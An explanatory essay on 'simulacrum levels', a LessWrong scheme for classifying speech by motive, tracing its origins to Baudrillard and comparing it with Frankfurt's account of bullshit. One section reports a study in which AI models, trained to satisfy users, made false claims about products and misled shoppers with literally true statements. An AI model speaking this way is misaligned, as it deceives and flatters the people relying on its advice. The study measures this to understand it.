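# Simulacrum level 1: speech as a sincere attempt to describe reality

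## The four levels and where they come from

"There's a lion across the river" is the stock example for simulacrum levels, a scheme that sorts statements by what the speaker is trying to do in making them. The scheme grew up among a small circle of bloggers on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A commenter called Strawperson worked out the lion example there, underneath *Simulacra and Subjectivity* (2020) by Benquo, the name under which the blogger Ben Hoffman posts. The speaker uses the same words each time, for a different reason:

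- Level 1: there is a lion across the river. The speaker says so because they believe it describes reality.
- Level 2: the speaker doesn't want to cross, or doesn't want anyone else to. They say it so that listeners will believe it and stay put, whether or not there is a lion.
- Level 3: the speaker is "with the popular kids who are too cool" to cross. They say it to show which group they belong to.
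- Level 4: "a firm stance against trans-river expansionism" went down well in focus groups. The speaker says whatever seems advantageous or fitting in the contest over groups and status, with no regard to fact.

A statement's object level is the set of facts it is literally about, as opposed to the social effects of saying it. In this example, those facts are the lion, the river and which bank the lion is on. A level 2 speaker still needs listeners to care about the object level, because they will stay home only if they think the statement is about a real lion. At level 3, a listener who goes to look for the lion has misunderstood the statement as a claim about where the lion is.

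Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart, and a couple of people in the same comment thread said they couldn't. Strawperson answered that at level 3 "what matters is that your side is winning", while at level 4 "what matters is that you're on the winning side". The example was an imaginary Soviet functionary who is a communist in the 1980s, a liberal democrat in the 1990s and a conservative nationalist by the 2010s. A level 3 communist would presumably have stayed loyal to the party even as it lost power.

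Strawperson had trouble finding an example outside politics, but Benquo gave one, a startup's business plan. A founder at level 1 writes the plan to find out whether the startup is worth trying. At level 2, the founder publishes a plan they don't expect to follow, to hide the real one from powerful companies that might crush it. At level 3, the founder writes a plan to feel like a Real Business. At level 4, the founder writes one because venture capitalists want to see one, and nobody involved thinks anyone else cares whether the plan is true, or even possible.

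The levels also describe what can happen to a whole group. Hoffman's *Simulacra and Subjectivity* illustrates this with a band of people who use words to build a shared map, a common picture of the world based on what they tell each other. At first, somebody says where the food is, and the band can walk towards it. Then somebody who knows where the food is says there's a lion there, and keeps the food. The lion was therefore already in the scheme, as a lie, before Strawperson used it. Once the map is inaccurate enough, people hear "There's food over there" as a bid to get everyone moving in that direction, and argue about it as one. Anyone who tries to check whether there is any food looks naive or politically irresponsible. In the last stage, every assertion is a move in a game, and each player tries to think slightly further ahead than the rest.

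### Baudrillard's images

The number four and the word "simulacrum" come from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who published *Simulacra and Simulation* in 1981. Notes on critical theory from Middlebury College give the common definition of a simulacrum as a copy of a copy, so remote from its model that it hardly counts as a copy. Baudrillard set out four successive phases of the image. In the English version in Baudrillard (1988), *Selected Writings*, the image first reflects a basic reality, then masks and perverts it, then masks the absence of any basic reality, and finally has no relation to reality at all and is "its own pure simulacrum". The LessWrong authors usually quote a different translation, which has "profound" in place of "basic".

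One of his main examples is the religious icon. If a picture of God reflects God, it does no harm, and Baudrillard compares it to a sacrament. A picture that distorts God is worse, but believers can cope with it: "One can live with the idea of a distorted truth." He thinks the iconoclasts, who destroyed religious images, feared that the pictures had nothing behind them. He puts the decisive turning point between the second phase and the third, where signs go from hiding something to hiding that nothing is there. His modern example is Disneyland. Visitors can see that the park is make-believe, so they go on thinking that the rest of Los Angeles is real, which Baudrillard denies.

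Baudrillard asked what, if anything, is behind a culture's signs and images. The LessWrong authors mostly ask why a particular person said something. The two questions can easily have different answers. A worshipper who kneels in front of an icon and says a prayer they believe is speaking at level 1, but Baudrillard could still put the icon in his third phase.

Baudrillard and Hoffman disagree more deeply about maps. Baudrillard begins with Borges's story of imperial mapmakers whose map covers the entire territory, and says that now the map comes first and produces the territory. A few lines later he drops even that claim, because he thinks the difference between the two has disappeared. Hoffman's story depends on that difference, because the lion is either there or not, and a band with a bad enough map gets eaten. Baudrillard is therefore a poor source to cite in favour of going back to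 level 1, since he seems to have thought there was nothing left to go back to.

### From an email exchange to a pandemic

The LessWrong scheme dates to April 2019, when Hoffman posted part of an email exchange with Jessica Taylor, another writer in the same circle, as *Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra*. People often date it to 2020, when the readable posts about it came out. Hoffman and Taylor had been discussing what happens to job titles when companies give impressive ones to people with unimpressive jobs. Taylor said this was reminiscent of Baudrillard's book, which she hadn't read, and quoted Wikipedia's summary of the four stages. She then glossed stage 1 as honesty, stage 2 as lies, stage 3 as bullshit and stage 4 as pure power games. Level 1 started out as that one-word gloss, "honesty". Hoffman, who was also working from the summary rather than the book, took the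 job titles through all four stages.

One of the forum's moderators held off on featuring the exchange because it was rough. The moderators did feature the March 2020 post, though habryka, who announced this, called it "still not amazing at explaining the different levels".

In that post, Hoffman now thought that describing the levels as a straight slide from 1 to 4 hid a resemblance between levels 1 and 3, and another between levels 2 and 4. At level 1 people think in terms of facts, and a falsehood confuses them. At level 3 they think in terms of relationships, and they become just as disoriented when a social identity they rely on fails. Speakers at both of these levels are in earnest, whereas a level 2 speaker manipulates talk about facts from the outside, and a level 4 speaker does the same with relationships. Hoffman tried out new names for the levels, including "epistemic consciousness"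 for level 1 and "chaos magic" for level 4, but later called the attempt forced and premature.

The pairing matters for level 1 because it means that level 3 isn't always a corruption of level 1. Much body language, for instance, never had a factual meaning; people are just trying to stay in rhythm with each other. Hoffman also published a comment by Zack M. Davis, who sees the pure case of level 3 as a coordination game in which there is no right answer and everyone only needs to pick strategies that fit together. Davis also gives the example of someone who doesn't believe in any reality outside social life. That person hears "God doesn't exist" as an attempt to weaken the monotheists' coalition and give their possessions to the atheists. A speaker who means it at level 1 will struggle to get that listener to hear it as a claim about God.

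Zvi Mowshowitz adopted the scheme in *Simulacra Levels and Their Interactions* in June 2020, when he was writing regularly about Covid-19. He replaced the lion with "There's a pandemic headed our way from China". At level 1 that is a warning. At level 2 the speaker may want people to be careful, or may want to sell them hand sanitizer at a premium. At level 3 the speaker wants to stand with the people who are saying it, and at level 4 the speaker says it because doing so looks advantageous. The claim that no pandemic is coming can be read in the same four ways. Mowshowitz's main addition was that any statement has effects on all four levels at once, and that speakers differ in which of those effects they care about. He named the resulting types, such as the Oracle, who cares only about truth. By this point the scheme is about individual motives and mostly leaves out Baudrillard's culture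 of images.

In a shorter summary in 2023, Mowshowitz revised his definition of level 4 because he thought "advantageous" made these speakers sound too calculating. In his view, some of them do scheme, but most say what feels like the thing to say and have lost the ability to plan around it. This definition includes a claim about psychology. A LessWrong reviewer of the 2020 post had already asked how many power-seeking politicians and middle managers really lose the ability to plan, and nobody seems to have measured it.

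### What changed on the way

Soon after the Covid-19 post, Chris Leong asked the forum what people meant by the term. One commenter on Leong (2020), *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?*, pointed out that people who hadn't read the original book were passing around a theory about copies with no original. Mowshowitz said this had shamed him into ordering the book, which he didn't enjoy. He kept the four stages and discarded nearly everything else, including Baudrillard's hostility to capitalism, because he regards markets as one of the main things that keep people in touch with reality.

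He objects that the stages themselves miss what he considers the heart of level 3, allegiance to a group. He has a point, since Baudrillard's third phase concerns an image with nothing behind it, not group loyalty. Leong's example stays closer to Baudrillard. At first people pray in public because they believe. Then some pretend to believe, for the status. Eventually nearly everyone is pretending, and the lie is that a congregation of believers exists at all. Finally, prayer is a social move with its own rules, and no one needs convincing of anything. Leong noticed that the third stage here differs from Mowshowitz's level 3. Leong's worshippers are trapped in a pretence that the group keeps up, whereas Mowshowitz's level 3 speaker does identify with the group and expresses this as a factual claim.

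A LessWrong reviewer of the 2019 exchange said that Hoffman had blurred Baudrillard's last two stages by using the analogy in which 3 is to 4 as 1 is to 2. On this reading, people who see a stage 3 sign are still meant to think there is something behind it, as with an impressive title for work that the company doesn't do. This is no longer true of a stage 4 sign, and it doesn't matter whether everybody has seen through it. Another user replied that Hoffman's version differed from Baudrillard's but wasn't faulty, and that people had found it useful as it was. That seems right, as long as they don't also rely on Baudrillard's authority for it.

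Mowshowitz maintains that the two definitions describe the same thing from different sides. This is easy to accept for levels 1 and 2. For levels 3 and 4 it takes a good deal of argument, and some readers have preferred to cut the cord. In Leong's thread Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a plain grid:

| | About truth | About teams |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker asserts what they think is so, or what their own team asserts | Level 1 | Level 3 |
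| The speaker asserts what will give listeners the desired impression | Level 2 | Level 4 |

The grid doesn't depend on a history of decline or on French theory. Kokotajlo said he hadn't checked it against the primary texts and would bet that it differed from them. A later reviewer in the thread liked it but suggested dropping the word "simulacra".

These disagreements barely affect level 1. Taylor called it honesty, and Benquo told a commenter that it is "trying to describe the territory accurately". Baudrillard's first phase is different because it requires the image to reflect reality, not just an attempt to make it do so. If someone sincerely but wrongly reports a lion, the report is level 1 speech but doesn't meet Baudrillard's requirement.

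DirectedEvolution, who reviewed the March 2020 post for LessWrong's annual review, agreed that the four levels refer to something real, but had rarely found that sorting people's statements by level helped predict their behavior. The reviewer wanted to see somebody try to falsify the model. Another commenter, Dagon, had asked Hoffman for a case in which the levels predicted more than the ordinary view that public talk is a mixture of correct beliefs, mistaken beliefs and signalling, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

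## What makes a statement level 1

A statement is level 1 speech if the speaker makes it because they think it is true, and would drop it if they found out it was false. It can still be wrong, as with the sincere but mistaken report of a lion. A true statement can also be at another level. *My version of Simulacra Levels* (Kokotajlo, 2023) gives a dinner guest's "mmm your homemade hummus tastes great" as a typical white lie at level 2. If the hummus really is great, but the guest would have praised it anyway, the compliment is true and still at level 2.

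Mowshowitz thinks level 2 speakers say true things more often than not, on the principle that the truth is the best lie. Their motives can also be kind. Someone who told the public in early 2020 that there was nothing to worry about may have wanted to save masks for health workers. The statement is still level 2, because the speaker chose it for its effect and didn't care whether it was true.

LessWrong's wiki page *Simulacrum Levels* distinguishes the levels by what would make a speaker say the opposite. A level 1 speaker would switch given enough evidence. A level 2 speaker would switch if listeners started reacting the opposite way to the same words. A level 3 speaker switches when their group does, and a level 4 speaker switches when the opposite statement would benefit them more. For example, someone who warns of a pandemic to sell hand sanitizer would keep warning people after learning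 that the virus had stopped spreading, but would stop after learning that the warnings put people off buying sanitizer.

To pass the test for level 1, a speaker has to respond to evidence about the thing they actually said, because other evidence can also change what a manipulative speaker says. In one of Mowshowitz's examples, there is a tiger across the river, but the group isn't afraid enough of tigers, so the speaker tells them it's a lion. The speaker will presumably stop if the tiger leaves, but evidence about lions makes no difference to them, since they already knew there wasn't one.

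A commenter under Kokotajlo's post raised a more basic objection, that anyone who says something instead of just thinking it is by definition trying to affect what others believe about their beliefs. If that puts them at level 2, no speech is level 1. Kokotajlo disagreed, and gave the example of reasoning aloud at a whiteboard with somebody else in the room, without aiming to affect them. He also thinks many people answer questions by working out what is true, because they have a policy of saying what they think. This doesn't cover somebody who shouts a warning, since they obviously want people to believe it. But they can want that because the warning is true, and this seems close enough to what people mean by level 1.

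### Who would warn of a virus

Mowshowitz gives his types of speaker explicit rules, using the claim (V) that a virus overseas is likely to cause a pandemic here. Each speaker has a belief about V and a view on whether people would be better off hearing V or hearing it denied. For simplicity, he assumes that everyone thinks at least one of the two would be better than silence.

The Oracle considers only what they believe. They say V if they are confident it is true, deny it if they are confident it is false, and otherwise say nothing or "I don't know". The Trickster considers only the consequences, and says V or denies it depending on which they expect to do more good by their own standards. The Sage speaks only if, as far as they know, the statement is true and does good. The Pragmatist weighs truth against consequences, and lies only if they expect the lie to do enough good to outweigh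 their reluctance.

| The speaker's view | Oracle | Trickster | Sage | Pragmatist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V is true, and saying it does good | Says V | Says V | Says V | Says V |
| V is true, but saying it does harm | Says V | Denies V | Silent | Depends on the stakes |
| V is false, but saying it does good | Denies V | Says V | Silent | Depends on the stakes |
| V is false, and saying it does harm | Denies V | Denies V | Denies V | Denies V |

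In the top row, every type of speaker gives the same warning, so a listener who later finds out that it was true learns nothing about which type gave it. The types say different things only when the speaker thinks that the truth will do harm or that a falsehood will do good.

Suppose a speaker believes V but expects the news to cause a destructive panic. The Oracle says V anyway. The Trickster says there is no virus to worry about. The Sage keeps quiet. The Pragmatist tells the truth if the panic looks mild, keeps quiet if it looks worse, and lies if it looks bad enough.

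A listener who knows the speaker's type can learn something from each type. An Oracle's warning is evidence about the virus, at least as good as the Oracle's judgment. A Trickster's warning is evidence only that the Trickster wants people to act as if a virus were coming. Mowshowitz thinks a listener can trust a Trickster in a way, by reading what they say as an attempt to manipulate. A Pragmatist is harder to read because they are honest about small things but may lie about large ones, where the listener most needs the truth.

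The Sage's silence often gives the answer away. Suppose the listener knows that this Sage worries about panic. The Sage would happily say if there were no virus, so silence means either that the Sage doesn't know or that the virus is coming (V). For example, suppose the listener initially thinks V is 10% likely, and that the Sage knows the answer 80% of the time. If V is true the Sage is always silent, and if V is false the Sage is silent only the 20% of the time when they don't know. Silence then raises the probability of V from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. To prevent this, the Sage would have to refuse to answer even when the news was good, which would mean withholding many harmless and useful truths.

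Mowshowitz says these are roles that people take in particular situations, and that few people stick to one of them all the time.

### Hard cases

Mowshowitz's Lawyer says only true things, but picks the ones that make the best case for their side. The Lawyer would drop any statement that turned out to be false, but would argue the opposite case only after changing sides, whatever the evidence. The Lawyer therefore fails the wiki's test, and Mowshowitz classes the role as a mixture of levels 1 and 3.

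Literally true statements can do harm when they mislead. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this practice, called paltering. One of their examples is citing an investment fund's "strong returns" without mentioning its high risks. They had AI models advise people in a simulated online shop, and estimated how much each kind of misleading talk reduced the value people got from their choices. For models trained to please the user, paltering reduced that value by an estimated 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53 for unsupported claims.

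One of Mowshowitz's commenters thought his list was missing a role, the Teacher. Teachers care only about leaving people with a more accurate picture, and will occasionally tell a half-truth to do it. Suppose the Teacher thinks a pandemic is coming from Italy, and somebody asks whether one is coming from China. Normally the Teacher would explain, but if they can only answer yes or no, they say yes, because "no" would leave the listener thinking no pandemic was coming. They'd say yes even if they expected the news to have bad effects.

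The Teacher's "yes" is literally false and the Teacher knows it, so it breaks the Oracle's rule. But it is an attempt to describe the world accurately, which is how LessWrong defines level 1. It also looks uncomfortably similar to calling a tiger a lion. The difference is that, with more time, the Teacher would give the full story, whereas the person who says "lion" would avoid it because it wouldn't keep anyone at home. On that basis the Teacher belongs at level 1, though anyone who wants to manipulate people can claim to be simplifying.

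People can also be wrong about their own level. In *A Crisper Explanation of Simulacrum Levels*, Ruthenis (2023) says that people at level 1 have no attachment to their model of the world and change it whenever it doesn't fit. In his account, a group can reach level 2 without anyone telling a lie. Two people fail to settle a disagreement and agree to differ. Others take sides, grow loyal to their side's view and start denying the evidence against it. Eventually they mistake their model for reality and, if asked, would say they were just describing the facts.

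Someone may believe what they say even though no amount of evidence would move them. They are at level 1 by Taylor's one-word gloss, "honesty", but they fail the wiki's test. It seems least confusing to classify the belief separately from the statement, and Kokotajlo extends the levels to beliefs. He suggests looking back at what went through one's mind. A person at level 1 imagined the claim being true, then false, and noticed which fitted the evidence better. A person at level 3 pictured the sort of people who make the claim and how likeable they seemed. Someone can sincerely report a belief they picked up in the second way, but their report is weak evidence.

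The standard objection to always telling the truth is the case of a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. One of Mowshowitz's commenters used it to argue that a pure level 1 speaker is a kind of drone who has to report the facts even when doing so hurts them. Immanuel Kant held in a 1797 essay that one must answer truthfully even here. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, points out that the example wasn't originally Kant's and doesn't involve a door. More importantly, the murderer threatens to kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no, so the Sage can't safely refuse to answer. The Oracle gives up the friend, the Trickster lies if they want to save him, and the Pragmatist presumably lies as well, but the Sage's rules permit neither answer.

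Timmermann explains that for Kant, the opposite of a lie is truthfulness, not truth. Suppose a householder is hiding a friend from a murderer and wrongly believes the friend is still in the house. An honest answer would send the murderer to the wrong place, while a lie might send him to the right one. Level 1 also requires truthfulness rather than truth. Johann David Michaelis, a theologian who wrote on the subject before Kant, recommended telling the murderer the truth because he would take it for a lie. A householder who did this to mislead him would be making a true statement at level 2. Most people would think a lie to the murderer is justified, but it would still be at level 2, because the levels classify statements by motive, whether or not the motive is good.

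### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* is the best-known philosophical account of not caring about truth. Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's indifference to how things really are. It can be true, just as a counterfeit can be a perfect copy. Bullshitters hide their lack of interest in whether their statements are true. The wiki's test for level 1 is whether the speaker would have said the same thing had it been false. The New Republic's reviewer of *On Bullshit* concluded that a president would have done so with one of his claims, so the president fails this test.

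A false statement is an honest mistake, and so still level 1, only if the speaker was trying to get it right. One of Frankfurt's examples shows what it means not to try. Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and said she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this an absurd response to a sick friend, but he thinks it bothered Wittgenstein that "she is not even trying" to get it right, rather than that she had got something wrong.

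Frankfurt draws his main line in a different place from the LessWrong writers. He groups the honest speaker with the liar, as opponents in the same game. Liars have to think they know the truth in order to steer people away from it, while bullshitters don't need to know or care what it is. Level 2 contains both liars and bullshitters, because Mowshowitz's Trickster, who warns of a virus without caring whether there is one, is a bullshitter by Frankfurt's definition. Level 2 therefore doesn't match Frankfurt's category of lying, although Taylor's original gloss, which had lies at stage 2 and bullshit at stage 3, sounds like the same division.

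Some of Frankfurt's bullshitters belong at higher simulacrum levels. His Fourth of July orator talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance so that people will think he is a patriot. That is level 3 if he is one, and probably level 4 if he isn't. But some level 3 talk isn't bullshit. Frankfurt makes an exception for bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions and everyone understands that nobody is committed to them. Bullshit involves a pretence, and nobody is pretending if the whole group knows that "there's a lion across the river" is only a slogan.

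Liang and colleagues made Frankfurt's idea measurable in language models. They compare a model's belief (the probability it assigns to a statement) with whether it then claims that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two over many statements. A model that always says what it believes has r near +1, even if its beliefs are mistaken, and one that systematically lies has r near −1, so both score close to 0 on the index. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. The index groups honest speakers with liars, as Frankfurt does, so identifying level 1 speech also requires checking the sign of r.

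They tried this on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Here the ratings rewarded immediate satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time after. The models had mostly stopped reporting what they believed, though they hadn't become much more confused about the products. These are old models, so the percentages don't carry over to current ones, but the experiment shows that a model can have accurate beliefs without speaking at level 1. The index doesn't measure why a model's claims match its beliefs, so a salesman who praises only good products because those are the ones that earn him a commission would look perfectly sincere.

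### Other places to draw the line

Sorting the levels only by whether the speaker cares about truth separates level 1 from the other three. Hoffman instead groups levels 1 and 3 as sincere, and 2 and 4 as manipulative. He explains this in terms of subject and object. At level 1, talk about facts is part of how the speaker understands the world. Hoffman calls this having objectivity "as subject". At level 2, the speaker treats such talk as an object to use on other people.

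On this view, levels 1 and 3 are both sincere speech, but they differ in topic. Mowshowitz's Drone, who cares only about level 3, is honest in this sense. If a Drone says that a virus is coming, you can trust that the Drone thinks their side is currently saying so, but not that there is a virus. Hoffman's pairing helps explain why people at level 3 don't feel they are lying, but a listener who wants to know about the virus still has to separate the two levels.

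Kokotajlo's grid keeps level 1 as a separate category and narrows it. In the first version, in *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?*, a level 1 speaker asserts a statement if they think it is true "and not otherwise". The 2023 version turns the four boxes into questions, and a statement's level depends on which question most led the speaker to say it. At level 1 the question is "Is it true?", and at level 2 it is how the statement will influence other people's beliefs. Kokotajlo calls levels 1 and 3 deontological (the speaker follows a rule) and levels 2 and 4 consequentialist (the speaker looks at results). He widened the consequentialist row after Richard Ngo pointed out that people sometimes say things simply because a rival will find them hard to answer.

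The grid oddly puts a truthful statement at level 2 if the speaker chose to make it mainly for its consequences. This may be true of a doctor who considers what a diagnosis will do to a patient and decides that the patient is better off knowing. Kokotajlo accepts that real cases are often mixtures. Even so, his level 1 fits people who answer frankly out of habit better than people who tell the truth after careful thought, and many would consider the second group at least as honest.

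Hoffman later moved the line again. Looking back on the 2019 email exchange, he wrote that the difference between levels 1 and 2 had turned out to be "not very interesting" compared with the differences between the two combined, level 3, and level 4. This would put level 1 in a broader category of talk in which facts still matter, and bring the scheme closer to Frankfurt's. Frankfurt groups honest people with liars because liars keep track of the truth, whereas people who bullshit too much can lose the habit of paying attention to it.

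That is a good reason if the question is whether a group can still notice a virus. A group of liars probably can, since each of them has to know what they are lying about. But it's a poor guide for someone who has just heard a warning and is deciding whether to stock up on food. They need to know whether the speaker believes the warning, so the line between levels 1 and 2 matters most to them.

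## How sincere description is lost and recovered

A job title is supposed to let outsiders know what somebody does. In the 2019 emails that started the LessWrong scheme, Hoffman imagined four "worlds" in which outsiders can learn progressively less about people's work from their titles.

In world 1, a company needs supervisors to coordinate its projects, so it promotes people who seem capable and gives them a different title to keep track of who does what. This benefits the company and its good managers, because another employer who sees "manager" on an application can infer that the applicant has run things, learned something from it, and was chosen by someone who stood to lose by choosing badly.

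Those inferences make the title valuable, so in world 2 companies start giving it out as a perk. Hoffman mentions the common advice that early employees at a startup should negotiate over their titles, because if the company grows it will be awkward not to make them real executives. The company can offer a title in place of some pay, and good negotiators benefit. An outside employer can no longer tell from the title what work the applicant did, though it may still be a clue to how good they are at getting such perks.

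In world 3, job titles mostly make their holders feel better. "Vice President of Sorting" impresses nobody in the industry, and interviewers can no longer even infer from it that the applicant drove a hard bargain. They know to ask what the applicant actually did, or to call around about their reputation. But the title lets the holder feel like a manager instead of a labourer and probably impresses their parents, and the company gets a happier worker without paying more.

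In world 4, almost everyone understands that titles refer to nothing, and no meaningful titles are left to compare them with. People gain by telling a good story about themselves, and listeners go along with it even though they know the evidence is worthless. Hoffman's examples include Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, but she seems a poor fit. Her investors lost money because they believed her claims about the technology, which makes it ordinary level 2 deception.

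Taylor pointed out that people in the same place are in different worlds at once, and that the savvier ones exploit the labour of those who think they are still in world 1. For example, one employee might take on a manager's workload because they believe in the title, while a colleague takes the title and leaves the work to them. Taylor also noticed that an empty title still predicts more bargaining power, because the holder can threaten to leave as long as other companies hire people with good titles.

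Dagon, who does a fair bit of interviewing, thought Hoffman was making too much of this, because competent recruiters know what each company's titles usually mean and discount them. Dagon also argued that language is always a mixture of cooperation and contest, because all speakers try to give other people ideas that benefit the speaker, and only some of these also benefit the listener. Hoffman replied that the recruiters succeeded by investigating for themselves, whereas in world 1 the words save people the trouble of investigating. Dagon is probably right that there is always a mixture, but the proportions matter a great deal.

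### Free-riding on trust

A company that hands out empty titles free-rides on the companies that use titles accurately. It benefits from outsiders' trust in titles and makes that trust a little less justified. One of Mowshowitz's commenters compared the process to mimicry in butterflies. Suppose that black and red butterflies are poisonous and predators learn to leave them alone, which benefits both. Harmless butterflies then evolve the same colours and get the same protection. As they become more common, predators have less reason to avoid the colours, and the poisonous butterflies lose their protection too. Changing colour wouldn't easily help them, since predators haven't learned to avoid the new one. The commenter feared that the slide from level 1 to level 2 might be impossible to stop for the same reason.

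The same thing can happen to warnings about lions. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. There is a lion across the river 5% of the time. Honest speakers warn only when there is one, but a share *s* of speakers always warn, perhaps to keep the food over there for themselves. If a listener meets a speaker at random and hears a warning, the chance that there is a lion is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*s*)

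Suppose that meeting a lion means a loss of 100 and staying home means a loss of 20. Staying home is then worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a lion is above 20%. Listeners who ignore all warnings meet a lion on one trip in twenty, so they lose 5 per trip on average.

| Share who always warn | Chance of a lion, given a warning | Average cost of heeding warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
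| 0.1 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 0.21 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.5 |

Once *s* passes about 0.21, listeners do better to ignore all warnings, so nobody stays home, even though nearly four in five speakers are still completely honest at that point. The warnings have already lost almost half their value at *s* = 0.1.

The liars lose out too, because nobody leaves them the food once nobody believes the warning. If lying takes even a little effort, *s* should therefore settle near 0.21 instead of rising to 1. At that level, warnings are hardly worth hearing. A group can tolerate more lying when the stakes are higher. If the loss from a lion were 300 instead of 100, it would make sense to heed warnings until *s* reached about 0.74.

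### Whether the levels come in order

Level 2 has to come after level 1 in this example, because a false warning works only if some warnings are true. The move from level 2 to level 3 is harder to explain. Kokotajlo, in *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?*, called the slides from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 obvious, but found the one from 2 to 3 only somewhat plausible. It may happen when nobody believes a warning any more and the people who keep repeating it have another reason to, such as to associate themselves with others who repeat it.

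Raemon, one of LessWrong's moderators, doubted that the levels arose in order. Ancient hunter-gatherers may have learned to deal with physical facts and with each other at the same time, and social life may well be older than language. If so, some talk was about the group from the start, like the body language Hoffman mentioned, and did not begin as honest description. Mowshowitz replied that the progression is real, and that level 1 came before levels 2 and 3 even if all of them are older than speech. Neither had evidence about prehistory, but Mowshowitz also said that the scheme is useful even if the levels did not arise in order.

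In the same thread, Raemon more usefully suggested separating two ideas that the scheme combines. One is how a particular map, such as a set of job titles, drifts from what it used to describe. The other is how people treat physical facts as opposed to social ones. Job titles can decay through the levels in order even if human speech as a whole never did. They also don't fit the usual definition of level 3 very well, because someone who calls themselves Vice President of Sorting isn't telling you much about which team they are on.

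### Why sincere speakers are misheard

Mowshowitz describes a village where "There's a lion across the river" almost always means that the speaker is with the popular kids. Someone who sees an actual lion can say that they aren't trying to be cool and that the lion is real, but if this works, the cool kids will soon start saying it too. In the worst case, nothing the speaker says will make the villagers think of a real lion. If the villagers still hear both meanings, the speaker has a chance of being understood, but will probably lose some popularity by insisting on the literal one.

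One commenter took this as a challenge and wrote a speech for the person who saw the lion. In it, the speaker calls the popular kids cowards who wouldn't know what to do about a lion, complains about having to sound like them, and adds that this time there really is one. The speech relies on saying something that no member of the group would say. It could work once, but the commenter admitted that sneering at people who cry wolf might become the next cool thing to do.

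People can also mishear a sincere statement as an attack. Elizabeth (2020), in *Negative Feedback and Simulacra*, collected five cases of this. A man tried his girlfriend's cooking, liked it, and put hot sauce on the next bite, and she said he was insulting her cooking. A martial arts school let students skip its warm-up class, but when Elizabeth did her own exercises on the next mat because the official ones hurt her, the school considered it very insulting to the instructor. Elizabeth herself got angry when a friend asked whether a CD might snap if she dropped it into a library's book return slot, although she couldn't deny that the friend had a point. Mowshowitz (2020), in *Response to (Elizabeth @ LessWrong)*, called these relatively clean examples of a common problem.

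The most interesting of the five concerns Elizabeth's review of a retreat run by MAPLE, a monastery, where she had a miserable time. A friend thought the review was important but insisted that she owed MAPLE a chance to read it first and publish a response alongside it. Elizabeth eventually noticed that nobody expected MAPLE to print its critics' views next to its own promotional material. If people treat criticism as an attack and praise as neutral information, criticism is harder to publish than praise, and readers will see too many good reviews even if every reviewer is honest.

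The five cases may not all come from a decline in honest speech. A commenter on Elizabeth's post saw a simpler pattern: one person makes something as good as they can, another adjusts it, and the first feels slighted. That could happen in a group where nobody had ever lied. Another comment, from a reporter, is a better example of the decline. The reporter wrote that people often answer a question with "What I think you are asking is...", even though the reporter only ever means the literal question. Elizabeth admitted that she first reacted to the comment with suspicion, because reporters frequently lie to the people they interview. Those lies lead people to distrust honest reporters too, just as false warnings lead people to distrust honest speakers.

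The problem gets worse when the sincere statement is that somebody else is lying. *Can crimes be discussed literally?* (Hoffman, 2020) gives the example of American plea bargains, where defendants are expected to affirm under oath that nobody used threats or promises to get them to plead guilty. The courts rely heavily on such pleas. Hospital staff also certify that they gave medication and tests on schedules they couldn't have kept with so many patients per nurse. Hoffman expects that if you call this lying, people will hear an attack and answer that everyone does it and the system wouldn't work otherwise. Words like "lie" and "fraud" have a literal meaning, but people also use them to call for punishment. Hoffman toned down a sentence about physicians in *Simulacra and Subjectivity* to avoid a fight.

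A commenter, Jonathan Monroe, objected that a plea bargain deceives nobody, since the judge knows what is going on. Monroe thought the oath was closer to a white lie and belonged at level 3. Hoffman asked why only the judge should count, when hundreds of millions of Americans know much less about the courts and the oath lets officials tell them that the system forbids forced confessions. Hoffman seems to be right, at least about the public, because the same words can be level 3 between a defendant and a judge and still mislead somebody who reads the record.

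LessWrong's later reviewers disagreed about what to do. Ben Pace, in a review of *Can crimes be discussed literally?*, wrote that he had first thought the post was wrong, but had since received many requests not to talk about what a person or group was doing. Another reviewer thought that any neutral word for lying would soon sound just as bad, and that it would be a mistake to want one, because shame keeps the worst liars from being even worse. This is a serious objection, since in the lion example anything that deters lying helps keep *s* down. But in Hoffman's cases, shame has already stopped deterring lies. People excuse the false statement because it is routine, and disapprove only of whoever mentions it.

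### Level 3 as a way to coordinate

John Wentworth (2021), in *Simulacrum 3 As Stag-Hunt Strategy*, argues that level 3 can solve the problem posed by the stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses to hunt rabbit or stag. Hunting rabbit always brings a small reward, while hunting stag brings a large one if everyone does it and nothing otherwise. Everyone would prefer the stag, but a player who isn't sure the others will hunt it will play safe and hunt rabbit.

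Suppose somebody announces that hunting stag is the better choice whatever the others do. This is false, and nobody believes it. But they would all like a stag, so they pretend to believe it, and each sees the others pretending. Each can now expect the others to hunt stag, which makes hunting stag the right choice. Wentworth calls this pretending to pretend.

Wentworth's real-world example is a graph in T-Mobile's 2016 annual report. The curve bends upwards, but the numbers printed on it grow in an almost perfectly straight line. Serious investors have their own spreadsheets, so his best guess is that the graph isn't meant to fool them. A phone network becomes more valuable as it grows, so each investor wants to put money in if enough others do, and the graph gives them all something to play along with. He doesn't think anybody has to plan this, because managers may notice that companies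 grow when they try to look good. The explanation is ingenious, but the graph could just as easily be a level 2 attempt to impress people who don't read the numbers. Wentworth has no evidence that investors saw through it and played along.

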